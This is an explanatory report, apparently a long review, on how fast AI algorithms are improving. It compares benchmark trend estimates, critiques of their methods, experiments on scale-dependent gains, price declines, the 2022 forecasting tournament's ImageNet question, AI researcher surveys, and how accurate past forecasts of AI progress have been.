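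The levels are also not fully independent, because a model counts at every level up to its score. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first entry at 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models missing from the data probably reached some of those levels earlier.

One reader of Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the result. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and a trend that starts from an inefficient model makes later models look very efficient. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The reader withdrew the claim but noted that removing only two models had lowered the mean a lot, and that the median was the better summary.

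The reader's other objection is harder to answer. The method can't produce a rate below 1x, because a record for the least compute can only fall. Even so, its results range from 1.15x to the 2.65 × 10^16 mentioned above, depending on the score level and version of the data. That is a strong reason to distrust any single value. Scher agreed, but said that even the low end of his results was generally above the 3x he used to believe. His overall guess of 20x for the following year also draws on other studies.

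Missing models could make the estimates too high or too low. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good compute estimate, but it would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute. Including it would make the trend at that level less steep. In most cases, though, the reader expected missing closed models to make the estimates too low.

Even a perfect version of this analysis would give only a catch-up rate, not the rate at the frontier.

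### Laboratories with different software

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good software on any given day. In a short critique, Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can bias the rate. He simplifies the equation to the part about data and takes logarithms:

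ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

As before, L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and Y is the year. The new term, ε, is how far a laboratory's methods for using data are ahead of the average for that date. Analysts can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it and calculate the rate of progress as β_year/β.

If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data, which makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If they use less data, both errors are reversed. Whitfill sees arguments for both possibilities. A company with a strong data-engineering team may have both large datasets and good methods, but a company whose methods already give it the best model has less reason to pay for more data.

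To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated records with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

His claim that the published rate may be about nine times too fast comes from a different comparison. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Because the rate is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides it by about nine. Applied to the whole of the published estimate, this would cut the continuous growth rate from 0.99 to 0.11 per year, or from 2.7x a year to about 1.12x, and lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

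Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. One possible reason is that the experiments estimate β after subtracting the loss that no amount of data can remove, whereas the preferred equation in the 2024 study has no term for that loss. Without that term, a given amount of extra data reduces the loss by a smaller percentage, which makes β smaller. But a year of better methods also reduces the loss by a smaller percentage, so β_year shrinks too, and the ratio may hardly change. Ho still describes the critique as potentially quite devastating for his estimate.

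Mertens and colleagues provide a partial test, because they estimate a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. Their data cover 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They convert each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and fit an equation with terms for training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.692. The shared gain in efficiency is therefore:

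10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5x

Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Models from the same company also vary widely. After adjusting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient with compute as those at the 10th percentile.

The assumption of equal software is clearly false, but dropping it still leaves shared progress of about 3.5x a year, far above 1.12x. This doesn't refute Whitfill, because Mertens and colleagues study a later period, and a company may still decide how much compute to use after seeing how good its latest methods are. The estimate from Mertens and colleagues is also fragile. In the full sample, the entire gain appears by the middle period, between late 2023 and mid-2024. Using only the 122 models from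 major developers, the same formula gives a gain of just 2.2x over the whole period, and the uncertainty range includes no progress at all.

### Better data and larger teachers

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

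Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better models and better data experimentally. They changed the model design from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, which has a newer optimiser, normalisation and other components. They changed the data from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Data accounted for most of the gain, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

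Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison of pre-training datasets, in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. The creators of the best new dataset claimed a tenfold gain, which is still small beside the 22,000-fold total that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test, because educational text can help a model answer exam questions much more than it helps the model predict ordinary web pages.

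The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly even when algorithms improve quite slowly. A recent project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a breakdown: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running the hardware more efficiently and 8x from better data. On those figures, algorithms and data together reduced the compute needed by about 1.7x a year, and algorithms alone by less than 1.3x. The breakdown is one person's rough guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

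Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, so the measured efficiency gain depends on whether the larger model's training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. Counting DistilBERT alone gives an efficiency gain of about 33x, but someone starting from scratch would have to train BERT first, using 103% of BERT's compute in total. The same problem arises when a large model generates the training text for a small one. Millidge gives the example of Microsoft's Phi series, which may partly explain why Microsoft does so well in Mertens and colleagues' comparison.

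Scher includes distilled models because companies that are catching up can learn from the models ahead of them. This seems right for a catch-up rate. At the frontier there is no better model to learn from, so including gains from distillation would overstate progress there. But known cases of distillation can't explain the 6x a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, because their main fit excludes those models.

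### Training to the test and post-training

Benchmark scores can rise faster than general ability if developers train models on similar questions or the questions leak into the training data. Later models have had more opportunity for both, which makes progress look faster. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41x to 186x. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

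Scher's index may bias the comparison further, because it gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks that require software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. Scher accepts this because he cares about how people use models now. Ho thinks tuning to tests is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since newer models also do better outside the benchmarks.

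Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, present a related problem. Scher uses their scores at the highest reasoning effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute on each answer. The reader who had questioned his method argued that training compute was therefore no longer a good proxy for cost. Scher considers this a minor issue when the concern is misuse. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which is little for most attackers.

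Post-training can bias estimates in either direction. Leaving out the compute it uses makes a model look more efficient than it is. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models he analyzed, though Grok 4 is an exception. But measuring only pre-training loss, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did, misses the gains from post-training.

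How much post-training adds to the yearly rate is very uncertain. Ho's survey for Epoch AI found three figures. In one set of calculations, individual post-training techniques usually gave gains of 5x to 30x each. In another estimate, early reasoning training improved results on two benchmarks about as much as using ten times the compute would. Both describe single improvements, and it isn't clear how often developers find new ones. The only yearly figure was Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x. If this were right and independent of the 3x for pre-training, the combined rate would be 9x a year. That is probably the simplest reason to expect a total well above 3x, but it relies on a number Anthropic didn't explain.

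Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon estimate partly avoids this problem because METR tests finished models, after post-training. They use the following equation, in which all growth rates are continuous:

growth in algorithms = (growth in time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth in training compute

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its continuous growth rate is 1.19 per year, and if compute grows 4x a year, its rate is 1.39. The rate for algorithms is then 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or about 3.4x a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the algorithmic rate at 1.265, or 3.5x a year, using a somewhat different set of models.

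The answer is sensitive to the elasticity. In the same example, an elasticity of 0.35 would give more than 7x a year, and 0.6 would give 1.8x. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and mostly inferred the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. Their results also show some levelling off among the largest models. If extra compute really helps less at that scale, the elasticity there is lower and the rate of algorithmic progress is higher.

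### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All the fitted rates above assume that a better method saves the same factor of compute in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised). Unlike the other studies, it relies on experiments in which the researchers chose both the methods and the compute. Whitfill recommends such experiments as a way to avoid his objection.

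They first tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual innovations. Starting with a small modern transformer, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together implied that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard language network before transformers, but the measured gain was only 7.9x.

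Estimates from other papers put the gains at about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these into the total brings it to about 76x, which is still too small by a factor of 290.

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. For both designs, the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, but it falls faster for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In the first version of the paper, the advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. The revised version compares the two designs at fixed levels of loss and gives 7.9x at the higher loss and 29x at the lower one.

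In the first pair of figures, compute increased 30-fold and the advantage 4.1-fold, which is about 2.6x for every tenfold increase in compute. If the pattern continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would be around 14,000x. By contrast, reversing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 barely altered how they scaled, so those changes seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

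The gain from dividing compute better between model size and data also depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws and assumed that developers had followed each piece of advice in turn, though for many models this is unknown.

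The revised paper combines these results to estimate the total gain by 2023, at a training compute of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Innovations that save the same factor at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The total gain over 11 years works out to 2.1x a year, compared with 2.23x in the first version. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but it is much closer to that figure than the estimate from the small-scale experiments alone. For a developer who never used more than 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20x, less than the improvement in hardware.

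A measured trend can show algorithmic progress when only compute is growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, so the usual method records algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their projections. As compute grows, the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs increases by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

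The main weakness is extrapolation. The transformer experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10^17, so applying them at 10^23 extends the trends by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the result. In the calculation that gave 14,000x, changing the exponent by a quarter would change the result by a factor of about five in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when they vary the difference in slopes by 25%, but the total gain is much less certain.

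The LSTMs may also have been tuned less carefully than the transformers, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, which would narrow the gap. The study also doesn't test improvements in data or post-training, and it stops at innovations from 2023. Ho points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

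Mertens and colleagues offer mixed evidence from real models. They found no significant change over time in how much extra compute raises scores, which fits the finding that innovations since 2017 work about equally well at every scale. But they also split the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half by training compute. Applying their formula to the two sets of coefficients gives a shared gain of 1.7x among the smaller models and about 51x among the larger ones. Each half has only 61 models, and the figure for the smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if gains depend on scale.

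*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests this is because compute was growing quickly, so researchers looked for methods that would work well with more of it. If compute stopped growing, they might put more effort into making small runs efficient, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past record can't settle this, because compute was growing throughout.

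### Falling prices

Prices give another estimate, about 3x a year, but it measures the efficiency of using a model. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by 5x to 10x a year. To reduce the effect of changing profit margins, they then looked only at models that anyone can download and run. After they divided out hardware improvements of about 1.3x a year, about 3x a year was left for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22x on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

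The similarity to the 3x for pre-training is probably a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in prices to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which are cheap to run regardless of how much the large models cost to train.

Price estimates also depend on whether they measure the price per token or the cost per task. Scher found that the price per token for a given score was falling by 37x a year at the median score level and by 82x in his weighted mean. But newer models often use many more tokens per answer, so the cost of completing a task falls more slowly. He treats the slower figures in *The Price of Progress* as only a small reason to lower his estimate for training, because training and running costs aren't directly comparable.

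## What have experts been asked, and what rates have they given?

The clearest example of experts being asked about the rate of algorithmic progress is a 2022 forecasting tournament. Their answers imply gains of about 1.2x to 1.7x a year, slower than any of the main benchmark estimates for language models. But the question was about image recognition, where OpenAI's published trend was only 1.7x a year, and many forecasters started from that trend. Surveys of AI researchers have reached far more people, but their main questions are about when machines will be able to do various things, and a rate of algorithmic progress can't be inferred from a date alone.

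### The tournament and its question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies ways to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They went through four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*). FRI assigned them to teams, whose members exchanged written arguments, and each team summarised its arguments on a question in a "rationale". The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

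*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in discussions of threats to humanity, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much, so it makes sense to look at the two groups' answers separately.

Question 48 asked by what factor "training efficiency on ImageNet classification" would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Hernandez and Brown had put the improvement over AlexNet at 44x. Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date. For example, a forecaster whose 5th percentile for 2024 was 60x saw a 5% chance that the factor would be lower than 60x.

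This question is unusually precise for one about algorithmic progress. It specifies a task, a baseline and two dates, so researchers could in principle check the answers by training networks. With a question like "how fast are algorithms improving?", each respondent has to choose a definition.

Far fewer than 169 people answered each of the questions that Hadshar analyzed. Around 30 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts answered each one, and only five to seven of those experts specialised in AI. About a third of the experts worked in fields other than AI or general existential risk. Forecasters also had to divide their attention between this question and many others, since the tournament had 172 in total, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

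### From percentiles to a yearly rate

FRI didn't ask for a yearly rate. Hadshar inferred one from the growth between the two dates:

rate in OOM per year = (log10 of the 2030 factor − log10 of the 2024 factor) / 6

One team, for example, calculated factors of 382x for 2024 and 9,768x for 2030. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 2.58 and 3.99, which differ by 1.41 over six years, so the rate is 0.23 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

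For each group, Hadshar took the median of everyone's 5th percentiles for 2024 and for 2030 and calculated the growth between the two medians, then did the same with the 95th percentiles to get the other end of the range. The results were 0.09 to 0.2 OOM per year for superforecasters and 0.15 to 0.23 for experts. A companion post, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), uses the superforecasters' 50th percentiles and finds that the compute needed halves every 1.6 years, or 0.19 OOM per year.

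| Basis of the rate | OOM per year | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 5th percentiles | 0.09 | 1.2x | 40 months |
| Superforecasters, 50th percentiles | 0.19 | 1.5x | 19 months |
| Superforecasters, 95th percentiles | 0.20 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Experts, 5th percentiles | 0.15 | 1.4x | 24 months |
| Experts, 95th percentiles | 0.23 | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Hernandez and Brown's trend | 0.23 | 1.7x | 16 months |
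| Erdil and Besiroglu's trend | 0.40 | 2.5x | 9 months |

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply a rate almost at the top of their range. The range's midpoint, 0.145 OOM per year, is about a quarter lower than that rate.

The calculation also ignores any slowdown that forecasters expected before the end of 2024. For example, answers of 100x for 2024 and 1,000x for 2030 would give an inferred rate of 0.17 OOM per year. But training efficiency had already reached 44x in May 2019, so someone who gave those answers would expect growth of only 0.06 OOM per year from then until the end of 2024.

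### Why the range is not an ordinary confidence interval

Hadshar calls these ranges 90% intervals but warns that they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's interval for the same quantity. The percentiles describe how efficient training will be on each date, so the growth from the 95th percentile on one date to the 95th percentile on a later date is generally not the 95th percentile of growth.

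For example, suppose a forecaster's estimate of the level at the end of 2024 has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, and her estimate of the yearly rate after that has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, her 90% interval for the rate is 0.04 to 0.36. Her standard deviation for the level in 2030 is √(0.3² + (6 × 0.1)²), or 0.67, so her 95th percentile is 0.49 above her central forecast in 2024 and 1.10 above it in 2030. That gap widens by 0.10 per year, so Hadshar's method would give a range of 0.10 to 0.30 for the rate, about 60% as wide as her actual interval.

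The two ranges would match if all of a forecaster's uncertainty about 2024 came from uncertainty about a single constant rate. The five percentiles for each date don't show whether it did.

Taking medians across people also hides disagreement. If three forecasters give intervals for the rate of 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4, the median lower end is 0.1 and the median upper end is 0.2, although the group's views extend from 0 to 0.4. The result is the middle forecaster's interval, and it would be the same if the third forecaster had said 3 to 4.

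Hadshar's companion post says such a range can be treated as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. That seems wrong, because a confidence interval would show how much the median might change if FRI had recruited different people of the same kind. It would narrow as more people joined, whereas the median 5th and 95th percentiles would stay roughly where they were.

This affects how strongly the tournament contradicts the benchmark trend. Hadshar says that neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's 80% interval. That interval is 0.35 to 0.75 OOM per year in one of Hadshar's tables but 0.21 to 0.65 in another, and the second version overlaps slightly with the experts' range. Even a clear gap would be weak evidence of a contradiction if the tournament's ranges are too narrow. The central rates are safer to compare, and they still differ by about a factor of two, at 0.19 OOM per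 year for superforecasters and 0.40 for Erdil and Besiroglu.

### The forecasters' reasons

Forecasters who extended the trend gave estimates above the median, while those at or below the median expected the trend to slow. In one team, most members seem to have assumed that efficiency would keep doubling about every 16 months. The team that forecast 382x and 9,768x worked from the 44-fold gain over seven years. At that pace, efficiency would grow 8.7x over four years and 222x over ten, and multiplying each by 44 gives the two forecasts.

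That extrapolation is too low because it treats 44x, the level in May 2019, as the level at the end of 2020. Counting from May 2019 gives about 900x for the end of 2024 and 23,000x for the end of 2030. The error doesn't affect the yearly rate between 2024 and 2030, but the team's high forecast left out a year and a half of progress.

The simplest argument for a slowdown was that such fast growth is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. The team that made it also acknowledged that the technology was young, so rapid growth might continue. The argument would be more convincing if the mean came from a set of comparable technologies, but the image recognition data was a single seven-year series with a handful of record holders.

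Several teams thought researchers might lose interest in the metric, because developers were concentrating on very large models and users might care more about accuracy than about efficient training. One team reasoned that image classifiers would eventually be so good that further work on them wouldn't be worthwhile. Another noticed that nobody seemed to have submitted an entry to the public page where OpenAI had planned to keep tracking efficiency records.

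This is a good reason to expect slower progress on ImageNet, because OpenAI had claimed rapid gains only for tasks that had recently attracted a lot of investment. But it gives little reason to expect slower progress in AI generally, since researchers who stop working on image classifiers may move to language models. A forecaster could therefore give a very low answer to question 48 and still believe that algorithms for other tasks were improving as fast as before.

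The argument about hard limits has the same weakness, although its arithmetic is quite strong. EfficientNet, the record holder, used 1.56 billion operations per training image over all its passes. To reach 9,768x, a network that saw each image once could use only about 7 million operations per image. The smallest network in Hernandez and Brown's table used 140 million. Training on a fraction of the images would help, so there is no strict floor, but continuing the trend would require a new source of savings. Frontier language models face no such limit, because developers keep aiming for higher performance.

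Other forecasters considered how the figures get published. Improvements had come in jumps, and OpenAI rarely updated its table. One participant gave especially low forecasts to allow for long periods with no improvement. This is sensible if the answer is taken from the table, but it mixes a forecast of algorithmic progress with a forecast of how often OpenAI will update the table.

Some arguments for faster progress were weaker still. One team suggested that quantum computing might increase computing power and speed, but that would improve hardware, and the question was about how much computation training requires. Another pointed to newer networks that classified images accurately with far fewer operations than EfficientNet. But training compute also depends on the number of passes, and ShuffleNet v2 had needed more compute than EfficientNet even though it used about a third as many operations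 per image. A better argument was that efficiency would become more valuable as models grew and developers ran short of compute.

One team found no good way to choose between continued exponential growth and stagnation, and concluded: "No one seems to know."

### How much of the answer came from the trend

The superforecasters' central rate is about 80% of Hernandez and Brown's trend, and the top of the experts' range equals that trend. These figures and the participants' rationales suggest that many participants started from the published trend and lowered it to allow for a slowdown. Averaging the forecasts with the benchmark trend therefore partly counts Hernandez and Brown's measurements twice. If those measurements are too low because they start from an AlexNet-level threshold, the forecasts are probably too low as well.

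The discount also explains only a small part of the gap between the tournament's rate of 0.19 OOM per year and Epoch AI's 0.40. Of the 0.21 difference, 0.17 is the difference between Erdil and Besiroglu's trend and Hernandez and Brown's, and only about 0.04 is the forecasters' own reduction. Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis appeared in December 2022, after participants had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. If they had seen it, they might have given a much higher rate while being just as cautious.

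The forecasters added their judgement about how long the trend would last. That judgement deserves some weight, but it is hard to apply beyond ImageNet because it partly reflects fading interest in the benchmark and limits specific to a fixed level of accuracy. FRI later found that participants had underestimated AI progress on several other benchmarks, which is another reason to treat their judgement with care.

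Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had discounted the same trend two years earlier. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving times of 13 to 16 months and some older data, and assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve only every two to three and a half years. Her main reason was that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not for a very general system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

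The tournament's forecasters had no reason to make that adjustment, because their question was about a narrow task. Hadshar estimates that Cotra lengthened the halving time by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' central answer lengthens it from 1.6 years to 2.7, or 0.11 OOM per year. Anyone using question 48 to estimate a rate for general AI therefore has to decide whether to discount the trend a second time, with no guidance from the tournament.

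### What surveys of AI researchers ask

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 people gave in October 2023. All had recently published in leading venues for AI research, so the survey reached hundreds of times as many AI specialists as question 48 did.

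Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch. Each person answered for four tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Many also estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this being possible by 2047.

Converting a date like this into a rate of algorithmic progress requires several other numbers. The year 2047 was 24 years away at the time of the survey. If machines needed ten more orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, it would have to grow by 0.42 OOM per year to reach that level by 2047, or by 0.83 if they needed twenty. Most of that growth could come from spending, hardware or algorithms, so two respondents could give the same date but disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve.

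The surveys also asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first, compared with 56% and 18% in 2022 and 67% and 10% in 2016. Researchers in all three surveys therefore tended to feel that progress had sped up. But their answers don't show by how much, and they cover progress from every source. Faster growth in compute could create the same impression even if algorithmic progress were steady.

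The survey came closer to a rate when it asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Someone who has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has gone a third of the way would expect the rest to take another 20 years at the same pace. Grace and colleagues made this calculation from the answers and got a median of 19 years. But this pace is a fraction of the distance per year, and nobody knows how to convert that distance into compute. The pace again combines algorithms, data, hardware and spending.

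Even a judgement about how much of the progress came from algorithms would not be a yearly rate. If algorithms account for a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, then:

algorithmic rate = growth rate of training compute × s / (1 − s)

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. If a respondent attributes half of the progress to algorithms, this implies that algorithms also contribute 4x a year. A share of one third implies 2x, and a share of two thirds implies 16x. Respondents might find it hard to say which of these two shares is closer to the truth, yet the range from 2x to 16x covers much of the range in the benchmark estimates. The calculation also requires a measured growth rate for compute, so the result doesn't rest on expert judgement alone.

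The survey's answers varied with the format and wording of the questions. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave others fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement. Question 48 used only fixed percentiles, so we can't tell how much its answers would have changed with another format.

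Grace and colleagues also preserved disagreement when they combined answers. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, so someone with an extreme view makes the combined forecast wider. Doing the same with growth rates would show a group's uncertainty better than the tournament's medians do. FRI would need to ask each person for percentiles of the growth rate, because these can't be calculated from percentiles of the level on two dates.

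### More recent guesses

Individuals have recently given much faster rates than the tournament's participants did. Amodei's guess of about 4x a year is 0.6 OOM, Anson Ho's 10x is 1.0, and Scher's 20x is 1.3, compared with 0.19 for the median superforecaster in 2022. The difference doesn't measure how much expert opinion has changed, because these guesses are about language models and question 48 was about a fixed level of image recognition. The three guesses also lacked the set procedure and common definition used in the tournament.

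The experts' rates aren't independent of the benchmark trends either. Ho and Scher both produced trend estimates themselves, and Amodei's remark is too brief to show how much he relied on his company's private data.

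## How accurate have experts' answers been?

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI systems would improve more often than they have overestimated it. People seem to overestimate how much AI tools speed up their own work, although only one good experiment has compared such estimates with measured times. Correcting both kinds of estimate in the same direction for "expert bias" would therefore make one of them less accurate. Neither kind of evidence directly tests estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, but both give some idea of how far to trust them.

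### Forecasts of AI progress

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
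|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes are probably closer to one, because language models improved at all of these tasks over the same few years. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, though. They expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

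The tournament also allows a rough comparison between judgement and trends. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This favours trends only weakly, because the comparison covers every subject in the tournament, and many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules are hard to beat.

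Question 48, on the efficiency of image recognition, had its first deadline at the end of 2024. The institute's summary gives no result for it, and nobody can tell without new training runs whether the experts' answers, which implied gains of 1.4x to 1.7x a year, were too low.

Benchmark results also can't show indirectly whether experts estimated the rate of algorithmic progress accurately, because a forecaster who had the rate exactly right would still have underestimated the scores if they expected companies to spend much less on training than they did.

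Another group did better over a shorter period. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI published the results with the survey's organisers:

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
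| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI had announced its o3 model shortly after the survey opened.

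The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where some forecasters argued that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. But the models that Epoch AI had tried had solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more than that to reach the forecast of 88%. The forecast for Cybench was too low. Some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies not to publish high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

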